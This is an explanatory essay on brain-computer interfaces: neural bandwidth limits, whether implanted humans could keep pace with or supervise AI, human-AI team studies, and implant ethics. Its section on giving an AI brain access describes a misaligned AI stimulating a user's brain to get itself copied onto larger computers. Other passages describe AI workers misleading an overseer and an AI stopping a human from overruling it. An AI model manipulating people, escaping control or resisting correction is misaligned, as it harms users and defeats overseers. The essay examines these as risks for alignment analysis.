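In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) explains why better hardware would bring smaller and smaller gains. He separates three stages: the signal a device records, the brain states software can distinguish in that signal, and what the user confirms as her own expression. Much of the information is lost at each stage.

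Neuralink said in 2024 that its implant records about 200 megabits per second and can already transmit about one megabit per second wirelessly. The participant who spoke at 75 words a minute was conveying only about 6 bits per second, so nearly all of the transmitted data is raw material for the decoder.

Extra electrodes help a lot at first. They reduce errors and can turn a few crude commands into smooth control of a robotic arm. But once the software reliably recovers what the user intends, more electrodes only measure the same intention more precisely, and the user still has to decide what to do next.

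Maria also has to decide which of her thoughts to send. Suppose she is answering a rude email from her boss, and her implant detects "idiot", "unfair" and "thanks for the feedback" as she tries out each reply in her head. All three are real brain activity, but she wants to send only one, and the software can't reliably identify it until she has chosen. An implant that picked up more possible replies would give her more to check.

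Software can get round some of this by guessing what Maria wants. If it drafts three replies of 200 words each and she picks one, she has sent an email with a choice of about 1.6 bits. Jiang rightly counts such prediction as a real gain in communication. But the software supplies the extra words, and Maria could get the same help on her phone. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, likewise suggests conveying more intent with each spoken word as an alternative to a neural interface. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman saying "sip beer" to a robot that already knows her habits.

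Jiang also offers an explanation of how 10 bits per second can produce such complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. The rest depends on practised movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism. Similarly, two friends can settle an evening's plans with "The usual place?" because both already know the restaurant.

Jiang suspects that the brain's timing is adapted to the body's. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that this is because mammals' muscles work at similar speeds. If so, forming intentions a thousand times faster than the body can act on them would require a brain unlike any that has evolved. This is speculative, and Jiang accepts that the speed of people's inner thoughts "remains an empirical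 question".

### Putting knowledge and skills in

A direct link could also carry information into the brain, but Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this would add much. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and an implant would have to compete with a visual cortex that is very good at interpreting them. Extra data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it got faster too. Since that means most of the brain, Bostrom thought the necessary upgrade would amount to a complete artificial intelligence, which could run just as well outside the skull.

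This is a strong argument against using an implant as a better screen. But it doesn't apply to Musk's complaint about output, because people have no organ that sends out pictures as fast as the eye takes them in.

Urban and the science fiction writer Ramez Naam imagined inputs that would do more than a screen can. In the simplest version, the answer to a question would appear as text in the user's mind. In the most advanced, she could download *Moby Dick* and immediately have opinions about it, as if she had read it. Naam thought this would take a very long time to develop, if it ever came.

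Another of Bostrom's objections helps to explain why. As *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises it, each brain represents concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but brains have no standard format. One reader's idea of a whale may come from a museum and another's from a film, and the two ideas are stored in different patterns of connections. To install *Moby Dick*, a device would have to work out how a particular brain stores the concepts of whales, ships and obsession, and then change a huge number of connections to match.

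Bostrom considered whether the brain might do this work itself, learning to interpret an implant's signals as a baby learns to interpret signals from its eyes. People with cochlear implants do something like this, but it takes them months of practice, and they still have to listen to speech at the speed it is spoken.

Skills would be harder still to upload, because they depend on the body as well as the brain. In Jiang's example, a device copies the activity of a pianist's motor cortex into a beginner's. The copied pattern would also have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles and hearing, so a beginner with shorter fingers would miss the keys. People learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling, feeling the error and correcting it until they can balance. An implant might shorten the process by improving feedback or making the brain readier to change, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang's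 argument doesn't cover facts or abstract ideas, so it doesn't rule out uploading a list of French verbs.

### The case for high data rates

Paradromics makes implants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that high data rates matter. Yet its chief executive, Matt Angle, concedes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that Zheng and Meister's results seem to undermine the idea that people could transcend their limits through a faster interface. He also says the mind may be what limits the body.

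His best point is that detecting even slow decisions can require detailed recordings. A police camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few dozen bits to send. In the same way, a cheap headband can't pick up a 10-bit decision from a noisy brain. Jiang agrees. This justifies more electrodes but gives no reason to expect the user to make more decisions.

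Angle also calculates how much information it takes to describe a person's posture. With 14 major joints, ten possible positions for each and ten snapshots a second, the answer is

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

He uses this to show that the body can do more than the mind can direct. *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, a shorter article from his company, Paradromics, uses the same number as evidence that the brain must handle far more than 10 bits per second. The number is too high for either purpose, because it is calculated as if every joint could jump to any position ten times a second. Real movements, such as those of the knees during a walk, are much more predictable.

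Controlling a body surely takes more than 10 bits per second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include telling an AI what to do.

Angle's other main argument is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a ball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A blind, paralysed player could take part by hearing "It's a cat" and answering "Left", but would miss all the fun. Zheng and Meister had suggested that blind people could use spoken descriptions instead of implants, and Angle is right that many would rather see. This is a very good reason to build better implants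 for people who have lost a sense or the use of their limbs, but it doesn't support Musk's claim about speed.

Musk's strongest reply is that the measurements miss thoughts people never express. Zheng and Meister studied tasks with a right answer, which excludes activities such as dreaming. Musk told Urban that he could clearly picture a bouquet of flowers but would need many words to describe it even roughly. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) quotes the neuroscientist Vikash Gilja, who believes Musk imagines sending such pictures straight from one brain to another. The article suggests that extra bandwidth might matter more for this than for speeding up speech.

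But mental pictures may contain less than they seem to. The French philosopher Alain asked people who said they could picture the Panthéon in Paris to count the columns at the front, and they couldn't. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about an artist who draws whole cities after flying over them. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, from a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second.

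Even a vague picture might be quicker to send than to describe. If Musk's bouquet holds 300 bits of detail, describing it aloud takes about 23 seconds. An implant that sent it in one second would help a designer, but she would still need time to think of the next picture.

Angle's more ambitious suggestion is to connect implants to brain areas between the senses and deliberate decisions. The brain has already compressed sensory information by that stage, so a small signal might produce a rich experience. In the other direction, areas that plan movements might control a robot without the user directing every step. Some evidence for this came in 2015, when Tyson Aflalo, who later co-founded Merge Labs, and his colleagues showed that electrodes in a paralysed man's parietal cortex could pick up the goal of a movement he imagined, as well as its path.

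An implant that reads goals would save the time people spend carrying them out, but the man still had to choose each goal. To go much faster, an implant would have to act on thoughts before the user had chosen among them. That might be fine for swerving to avoid a child in the road, but it would be a bad way for Maria to answer her boss.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would have the same people do the same task with an implant and with their own hands and voices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used this design, but with a device worn on the head. Participants reached about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the device. This result reflects the limits of the device's sensors, which can't record single cells, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a good implant. The volunteers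 could be epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains and can still speak and type.

Each volunteer could memorize long lists of random words, so that reading speed didn't limit her and a language model couldn't guess the next word. A word chosen at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. After months of practice, she would send the words as fast as she could by voice, keyboard and implant, and confirm what she had sent. Researchers could also make the decoder ignore some electrodes to see how much they helped.

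If her rate levelled off near her best speaking rate as she got more electrodes, Zheng and Meister would be right. Musk has forecast an early milestone of 100 bits per second, or ten of these words every second. If she could reach that rate, it would mean her mouth and fingers had been limiting her.

Another test is to have a volunteer speak one message while steering a cursor to spell out another. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that a man controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second with electrodes in the brain area for speech. If the volunteer did both tasks at full speed, each channel alone must have been limiting her. If her speech slowed down by as much as the cursor gained, the limit was in her mind. In many simpler experiments without implants, psychologists have found that when two tasks compete, people usually delay the second.

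Neither test would capture unspoken thought. To test that, researchers could show a volunteer an unfamiliar picture, take it away and have the implant reconstruct it from her memory. They could then compare the reconstruction with what she could describe or draw in as much time as she liked. If the implant recovered in a second what took her several minutes to describe, Musk would be right that people have much more in mind than they can quickly express.

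## Whether a person joined to an AI could keep pace

Even a perfect connection would have a brain at one end, and that brain would think no faster than before. Altman argued for joining people to machines anyway in *The Merge*, his 2017 blog post. If two species both want to dominate the planet, he reasoned, they will come into conflict, because only one can. He thought a merge was probably the best people could hope for, since it would create "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

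He thought the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun. As evidence he cited phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel, and he admitted that he had been addicted to the internet. These are odd examples for someone who hopes a merge will protect people, because they describe people losing control to software. His argument also depends mostly on the word "care". Wiring a person to an AI that didn't care about her would not make her safer, and joining some AIs to people does nothing about the rest.

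"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things. A merged person might match AI's abilities, so that the pair could do anything an AI could do alone. She might stay economically useful, so that an employer would rather have the pair than the AI alone. Or she might stay in charge, so that what the AI does depends on what she wants. She could have one of these without the others, just as the owner of a racehorse is in charge of the horse but can't run as fast.

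### Why the person would fall behind

In *We have to Upgrade*, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) argued that people as they are now would lose control soon after AI reached human level. Upgrading them felt to him like the only route to a good future. The researcher Carl Shulman (2023) replied in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* that the available upgrades would not let anyone keep up for more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving the machine half of the cyborg while the brain stayed much the same. Soon nearly all the thinking would happen in the machine, and the cyborg would in effect be an AI system with a person attached.

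Commercial AI services often produce 50 to 100 words a second, about 20 to 40 times as fast as a person speaks. This is a fairer measure of the gap than the usual comparison of hardware speeds. An ordinary chip runs at over two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster than a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times a second. But that ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because billions of neurons work at once and a large AI model needs many billions of operations to produce one word.

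AI systems can also be copied, which widens the gap further. Raising and training an engineer takes more than 20 years, while a one-terabyte AI model can be sent over a fast network link (10 gigabits a second) in about 13 minutes, and the copy has all the original's knowledge. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* adds that AI systems can pass code and learned skills directly to each other, much as bacteria swap genes.

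AI is also getting cheaper quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a woman and her AI each do half of their joint thinking today, and she spends the same amount on computing every year. If each dollar buys 13 times as much machine thinking every year as it did the year before, her share of the total falls to 7% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.05% after three. Her share of the thinking doesn't measure her importance, though. A taxi passenger does almost none of the driving but still decides where the car goes. So Shulman's objection is strongest against the idea that she could match AI's abilities, and more argument is needed to show that she couldn't stay in charge.

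*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* challenges the assumption that brains stay the same. If everyone at Neuralink had an implant that made them smarter, they would design better implants, which would make them smarter still. But each round would take a long time. Neuralink took more than seven years to put its first device into a person, and it has not yet made a healthy person more capable. Suppose a new generation of implants arrived every five years and made engineers 20% more productive each time. Their productivity would double in 20 years. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold each year, the amount of AI that a dollar buys doubles in a little over three months. AI could speed up the design of implants, but it would also speed up the design of better AI, which requires no surgery or recovery time.

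### If a person decides one step in a hundred

The bottleneck rule makes the problem more precise. Suppose a project requires 10,000 decisions, and a woman working alone needs a minute for each. She would finish in 167 hours, or about four working weeks. An AI a thousand times faster would finish in ten minutes.

Now suppose she works with the AI but makes 1% of the decisions herself. Her 100 decisions take 100 minutes, the AI's 9,900 take about ten, and the pair finishes in 110 minutes. That is 91 times faster than she would be alone, but 11 times slower than the AI without her. **If a person must make 1% of the decisions, the pair can never be more than 100 times faster than the person alone**, however fast the AI gets.

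An implant that let her decide twice as fast would cut the total to an hour, which is still six times as long as the AI needs alone. She could save much more time by making fewer decisions. If she made only one, the pair would finish in 11 minutes, even without an implant. A minute per decision is also optimistic, because to decide well she would first have to understand what the AI had done since her last decision.

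Delegating like this may be sensible if she keeps the one decision that matters. But in a race against other pairs, whoever keeps the fewest decisions finishes first, so competition could gradually reduce her control even if nobody chose to give it up.

### Whether adding a person still helps

A slow human partner would still be worth having if she noticed what the AI missed. Chess players have tested this the longest. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer that examined 200 million moves a second. The next year he tried playing with a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes the aim as combining the best of man and machine. His first such match was in Spain against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. This time each player could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3 because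 the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

These partnerships became known as centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer. The software kept improving, and in a similar tournament in 2017 a program came first and the best centaur came third. People still cite the 2005 result as proof that humans will always have something to add.

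Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied what happens as the machine becomes stronger than its human partner. They paired a program that imitates strong amateur players with one that had taught itself chess, and had a "manager" choose whenever the two disagreed about a move. When the partners were about equally good, scoring 40% and 35% alone against the same opponent, the team scored 54% with the best practical manager. When one partner was much stronger, no team with a practical manager did better than that partner alone. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how each game would continue, still did better by occasionally choosing the weaker partner's move. The weaker partner's move was therefore sometimes the better one, but the practical managers couldn't tell when.

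A person who overrules a much stronger machine is in the same position. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls her an "asymmetric error channel" because she has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to spoil it. The review adds that she might still be valuable in setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. That is plausible, but chess is a poor test of it because a player's goal is simple and never changes.

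Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies from many other fields, most of them on systems that predate today's chatbots. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, highlight how much this depended on which partner was better alone. Teams outperformed the stronger partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, and did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

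The newer evidence on generative AI is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers:

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.53 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | 171 |

The first row should encourage someone deciding whether to use AI. For an employer who already has the AI and is deciding whether to add a person, the second row suggests that, on the tasks studied, even an unpaid person would often make the results worse.

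There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the second figure. Results vary enormously between experiments, and researchers can compare a team with an AI working alone only when the AI can do the whole task, which excludes much of the work where people are most useful. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. On the other hand, because experiments take time to publish, most of these tested weaker models than the ones people use now. If teams lose most when the AI is stronger, better AI could make the average worse.

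Medical trials show how much the design of the team matters. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors often didn't use the better answer GPT-4 gave them. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI diagnosed each case separately, and the AI then pointed out where they disagreed. The doctors' accuracy rose from 75% to between 82% and 85%, but the teams' accuracy was still not significantly different from that of the AI alone.

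In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took this to its conclusion in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will be better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors using AI. They expect it to be ready for some of these tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), and warn that keeping doctors in the loop could harm patients. Advisory Board (2026) notes that one co-author is a venture capitalist and another runs a health AI company, so both have a financial interest in the answer. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, whose members also have an interest, replied that doctors have to be in the loop and asked who would want an AI to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. The trials support Emanuel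 on diagnosis, but they offer much less evidence about examining a frightened patient or persuading her to take her medicine.

People may also contribute less to a team with an AI the longer they work in it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Critics objected that the patients in the two periods differed, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. If it does, a person whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes could slowly get worse at it.

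AI might at least learn when to ask for help. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models and people share control of a maze game in which either could reach the target but only one could move at a time. The three capable models almost never used the person when their own route was as short or shorter, but did on about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter. None of the models began by letting the person choose a direction without advice. The experiment was tiny, and its four human players had co-written the paper, but it illustrates how a person could be useful without being in charge.

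### Staying in charge

Someone who can't match an AI might still direct it. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favour of augmentation, imagines everyone running something like a company of AI workers, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Chief executives already manage people who know more than they do. But suppose each of a thousand AI workers makes one significant decision a minute, and their boss needs a minute to review each decision. In an eight-hour day, she can check 480 decisions out of 480,000. If the workers run 50 times faster, she can check only one in 50,000.

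A human chief executive copes because she can rely on auditors, the law and employees who mostly do what they are paid to do. An AI company would need replacements for all of these, and the replacement for dependable employees is alignment. If the AI workers honestly tell her what matters and follow her decisions, she can stay in charge through an ordinary screen. If they don't, a faster connection mostly lets them mislead her faster. Shulman argues similarly about implants, saying that an AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech very well, and that nobody should give an AI they don't trust access to their brain.

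Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to prove that an implant can't keep someone in charge indefinitely. The model starts with a brain of capacity Φ and a machine that can grow without limit. It then assumes that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the person's own brain. The machine can help, but the brain has to handle the information that passes between them, so this flow can't exceed Φ. If *g* is the amount of consent-related processing the pair can do, then

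*g*(Φ, flow) ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side depends only on the brain, so improving the machine doesn't raise it, while AI's ability grows exponentially. In the first stage people need no help, and in the second implants are enough. In the third, AI passes the limit, and people can compete only by enlarging the brain itself with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura recommends combining a smaller organoid with an implant, because a large one might change who the person is.

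The model gives little independent reason to believe in the ceiling, because the ceiling follows from the assumption about consent. A person also doesn't necessarily need more capacity to consent as the machine gets more powerful. A patient can validly agree to an operation without following every cut, provided the surgeon explains the risks honestly. Her brain does limit how many such decisions she can make and how well she can check the explanation.

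Kitamura counts processing in added organoid tissue as the person's own but processing in a chip as external, without explaining why cells grown in a dish should belong to the person more than a chip they have used for 20 years. The tissue would also grow too slowly. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. If AI's capacity doubled that often, and a brain's capacity rose in proportion to its weight, a person would need more than 500 kilograms of extra brain after five years to keep up. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast each technology can advance, but keeping pace depends mostly on those rates.

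Another reply is that the machine could become part of her, so that its decisions would be hers. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he always has it with him and automatically trusts what is written in it. But Margondai and colleagues point out that people shouldn't automatically trust AI output. Checking the machine's output would slow her down, but if she doesn't check it, it is hard to see in what sense she is in charge.

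### Other ways to keep up

Implants aren't the only way to narrow the gap:

| Option | Where it stands | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated minds | Partial models of fly brains | Probably decades away without superintelligence |
| Genetic enhancement | Embryo selection, with small gains | Children take about 20 years to grow up |
| Added brain tissue | Transplants in animals | No evidence that it raises intelligence |
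| AI advisers without implants | In wide use | The user still has to understand and decide |
| Slowing AI | No binding international agreement | Companies and countries have to cooperate |

Emulation could go furthest. An emulated person could run on faster hardware and make copies of herself, which would remove two of AI's biggest advantages over her. But she would still think like a human, and speed doesn't make up for lower-quality thinking. Shulman thinks people could gradually enhance emulations into superintelligent minds of human origin, but this would raise the earlier doubts about whether anyone survives so much change. He also warns that scientists might work out how parts of the brain compute, and use that to build AI, before they could emulate a particular person, so he sees emulation as something to attempt with the help of early human-level AI.

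Genetic enhancement is much closer to being practical but far too slow. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by at most about 11.5 points. That would matter a lot to a family or a country, but a child conceived today will not be doing research before the late 2040s. Editing adults' genes would be quicker if it worked. But Shulman doubts that implants could make adults much cleverer, because much of the variation in mental ability comes from early brain development, and the same objection seems to apply to editing adults' genes.

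Added tissue is the least proven. In 2022 researchers at Stanford transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where the tissue grew, connected to the rats' brains and responded to touches on their whiskers. There is no sign that it made the rats any cleverer. The state of the research supports a commenter in an online discussion of *Biological superintelligence*, who described it as the general consensus that neither uploading nor good brain extensions will arrive before human-level AI. The commenter admitted to having no citations ready.

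AI advisers have the great advantage of improving as AI does. A person with a phone gets the new model the day it comes out, while a person with an implant might need surgery to get better hardware. *Humanity's Next Leap* favours headsets and earbuds that read brain signals from outside the skull, and concedes that a better screen might be enough. It still calls augmentation "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up", but adds that nobody knows whether it would work.

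Slowing AI is the only option in the table that acts on AI rather than on people. It doesn't help anyone catch up by itself. If AI progressed at half speed, a person who could have kept pace for a few months could perhaps do so for twice as long. A pause that gave a generation of enhanced children time to grow up would have to last for decades and would be difficult to enforce. A shorter slowdown could still give people time to work on alignment, which they would need anyway to stay in charge.

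### Small gains before superintelligence

The best case for brain interfaces may therefore rest on a short-lived advantage. Shulman thinks their value would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as successfully aligning the first human-level AI. People will make those decisions, and even a few years' advantage could affect everything afterwards. *Digital humans vs merge with AI* likewise argues that interfaces matter while AI still needs human researchers to improve it.

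Suppose an interface made every alignment researcher 10% more productive for the five years before superintelligence. The field would get an extra six months' worth of work, about as much as it would gain if superintelligence were delayed by six months. If the risk of catastrophe is high, that could be very valuable.

If a brain-computer interface made alignment researchers 10% more productive, the researchers who make AI more powerful would want it too. If they gained as much from it, superintelligence would arrive sooner and most of the benefit to alignment research would disappear. To prevent this, alignment researchers would have to get the devices first, or the devices would have to help more with judgement than with raw output. There is also very little time, as companies have only begun the late-stage trials needed to sell implants to paralysed people. A healthy researcher would probably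 gain more from a better AI assistant than from brain surgery.

Shulman suggests a more unusual use, in which American and Chinese leaders let a device verify that they are telling the truth about a treaty on AI. The device would have to detect a lie from a powerful person who had practised beating it, though it wouldn't have to make anyone think faster. Today's implants mostly produce gibberish when people think freely. It would be easier to arrange for inspectors to check what the data centres are doing, and they could keep checking after the leaders changed their minds.

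## Whether people should want to be augmented

An implant could be worth having even if it never let anyone keep up with a superintelligence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, suggested that raising everyone's IQ by one point might be worth about 1% of a country's output. He also thinks cleverer people cooperate better, so people without implants would benefit from neighbours who had them. He noted that everyone might therefore want others to have the operation. But these benefits wouldn't necessarily answer the objections to having an implant.

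### Giving an AI access to the brain

An AI with aims that its developers didn't intend can influence the user of an ordinary computer only through what she sees and hears. The blogger niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that an implant that stimulates the brain would give the AI another way to influence her. People have practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain for an opponent that can make its neurons fire. The AI might use the implant to get her to copy it onto a bigger computer or let it into a factory.

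Experiments have shown on a small scale how this could work. At Columbia University, Rafael Yuste's team trained mice to lick a spout when stripes on a screen moved up and down, and recorded which neurons in the visual cortex fired. When the researchers turned off the screen and activated the same neurons with a laser, the mice licked as often and as promptly as they had for the stripes, according to Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026). The team had first made those neurons sensitive to light, so today's implants couldn't do this to a person.

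Some evidence also comes from people. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that patients who were awake during brain surgery felt a strong desire to move a hand or to speak when their parietal cortex was stimulated. When the researchers increased the current, the patients believed they had moved or spoken, although their muscles hadn't moved.

These results cast doubt on Musk's idea of the merge. He told Urban that the AI would feel like part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system do, and Urban concluded that "The AI would be me." But the surgical patients' urges also felt like their own, even though an electrode had caused them. If an AI's ideas felt like the user's own, she would find it harder to notice a bad one, and she couldn't tell from the feeling what the AI was trying to do.

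In a review, niplav found no clear account of how merging with an AI could tie its aims to the person's, but considered several possibilities. An implant could read how much she liked each outcome the AI proposed, and the AI could pursue her favourites. This might not work, because the brain probably doesn't store final values separately from plans and habits. She could also do the long-term planning herself and leave only short-term steps to the AI. Or she could follow the AI's reasoning in real time and overrule it, but then an AI with different aims would have a reason to stop her interfering.

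A person with a keyboard can already do most of this, but more slowly. So niplav concludes that an implant would mainly speed up supervision, and if a method of supervision doesn't align an AI, doing it faster won't help. At the current rate, AI progress would also offset a twofold speedup within months.

An implant that only records would avoid the danger of direct takeover. Its user could get the AI's replies on a screen, though the AI could still manipulate her that way, as it could anyone else. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of how valuable implant research is for alignment by about half, but still preferred work on understanding what happens inside AI systems.

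Sandberg also mentions the argument that merging would put people on the winning side. He says his phone and calendar already hold part of his mind, so in a sense he has merged with the machine. If AI turned the world into paperclips, he would have won, "but it wouldn't feel like winning".

### Whose act it is

When Maria answered her boss's rude email by picking one of three drafts, the email was hers because she read it before sending it. Whether an email is hers becomes less clear as the software does more and she checks less. In the UC Davis speech trial, some of the sentences the man produced at home were only mostly correct, so his family heard words he hadn't chosen.

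Harmful commands are harder to judge. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, ask whether a user is fully responsible for a command just because a recording shows that it started in her brain. The command might have come from an automatic thought she couldn't control. Sandberg similarly worries about an insulting message that came from one part of his brain but that he, as a whole person, didn't mean to send.

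Asking a BCI user whether she intended an action may not settle whether she did. In 2010 Margaret Lynn and colleagues gave volunteers a fake BCI and asked them to move a line on a screen by thought. A computer program moved the line, but the volunteers reported more intentions to move it when it moved often than when it moved rarely.

The simplest safeguard is to require the user to confirm any important action before it happens, but this would slow her down. It would also help only with implants that read the brain. If an implant stimulates the brain and changes what the user wants, she may confirm a choice she wouldn't otherwise have made.

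Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation. Their movement improved greatly, but about two-thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. A man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years told a focus group that he had begun to wonder whether an inappropriate remark came from the device, his illness or himself.

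In a Dutch case published in 2004, a man with Parkinson's became manic and ran up debts when his brain stimulator was on. When it was off, he was lucid but so disabled that he had to stay in bed. His doctors turned it off, asked him which state he preferred, and followed his decision to turn it back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Augmented people could have a similar safeguard, in which someone regularly turns off the device and asks whether they still want it. But this would work less well for people who had come to depend on the device, because being without it might distort their answer.

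These cases don't show that stimulation usually changes who people are. Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also affect personality, and Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that much of the literature on personality change after deep brain stimulation rested on little first-hand evidence. Some patients feel more like themselves with a device. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of approaching seizures and gave her the confidence to go out alone. She told Gilbert that she and the device had become one.

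### When declining becomes expensive

Leila and Tom are lawyers competing for a promotion worth $100,000. If both have an implant, or neither does, each has an even chance. If only one has it, that one wins. The implant costs its user $30,000 in fees, recovery time and medical risk. On average, they can expect:

| | Tom declines | Tom accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Leila declines** | $50,000 each | Leila $0, Tom $70,000 |
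| **Leila accepts** | Leila $70,000, Tom $0 | $20,000 each |

Leila is better off with the implant whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. So both have surgery, and each ends up $30,000 worse off than if neither had.

Sandberg distinguishes positional benefits like this one from absolute benefits, which people keep even if everyone else has them too. If the implant also made each lawyer's work worth an extra $40,000 to them, both would end up with $60,000, and the race would have left them better off. He thinks people in the lower half of the intelligence range would gain most in absolute terms, because they would make fewer mistakes that damage their lives.

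Brain implants provide no direct evidence of this kind of pressure, because none gives healthy people an advantage, but stimulant drugs offer a precedent. US Air Force pilots in the early 2000s could officially refuse to take amphetamines on long missions, but the consent form warned that a commander might then declare them unfit to fly.

Employers and schools already have brain-reading headbands. Some Chinese schools have tried them on pupils to measure attention, though scientists have questioned whether they work. Erler and Müller aren't sure that requiring workers to wear one is worse in principle than requiring them to attend a training course. They find it more troubling that workers would feel constantly watched, and that people may have a right to let their minds wander. They think civilian employers are unlikely to force implants on workers for the foreseeable future, and they worry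 more about armies, because soldiers have to follow orders.

The American and Chinese armed forces have reportedly considered using BCIs to let soldiers communicate silently, control swarms of drones and feel less fear or pain. An enemy who hacked such a device might be able to take over the drones or the soldier. Rival countries face the same incentives as Leila and Tom, but they have no employer who could forbid both of them from using the implant.

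UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It opposes explicit and implicit coercion, and UNESCO wants any workplace use to be strictly voluntary, with workers free to opt out at any time. It also opposes using the technology to improve the performance of healthy children. These rules would protect Leila from being ordered to have surgery, but she could still lose to Tom. A profession could ban implants, as sports ban doping, but it would also lose any absolute benefits.

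Pressure would be worse for people who couldn't afford an implant. Sandberg isn't very worried about this, because device prices tend to fall quickly. But he makes an exception for anything that needs a lot of skilled labour, which brain surgery does unless robots take over most of it. Erler and Müller add that some people's brain signals may be harder to read, so equal access wouldn't guarantee equal benefits.

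### What a recording gives away

Today's implants can't read arbitrary thoughts, but decoders will improve, and they could extract more from recordings that have been stored. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on brain data, asked, "what can you read from it five years from now", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group that Yuste co-founded, studied 30 companies that sell brain-reading devices to consumers. All but one had unrestricted access to their customers' brain data, and two-thirds could share it with others, according to Huxiu.

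The police might want these recordings too. In October 2026, UN officials presented a report from the Secretary-General warning that data from a gaming headset could become evidence in court (Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026)). The report calls for bans on coercive uses. In 2017, an Ohio judge allowed prosecutors to use data from a man's pacemaker in an arson case. In 2008, an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly because a brain scan supposedly showed that she remembered the crime. Two years later, India's Supreme Court ruled that the police could not force such tests on suspects.

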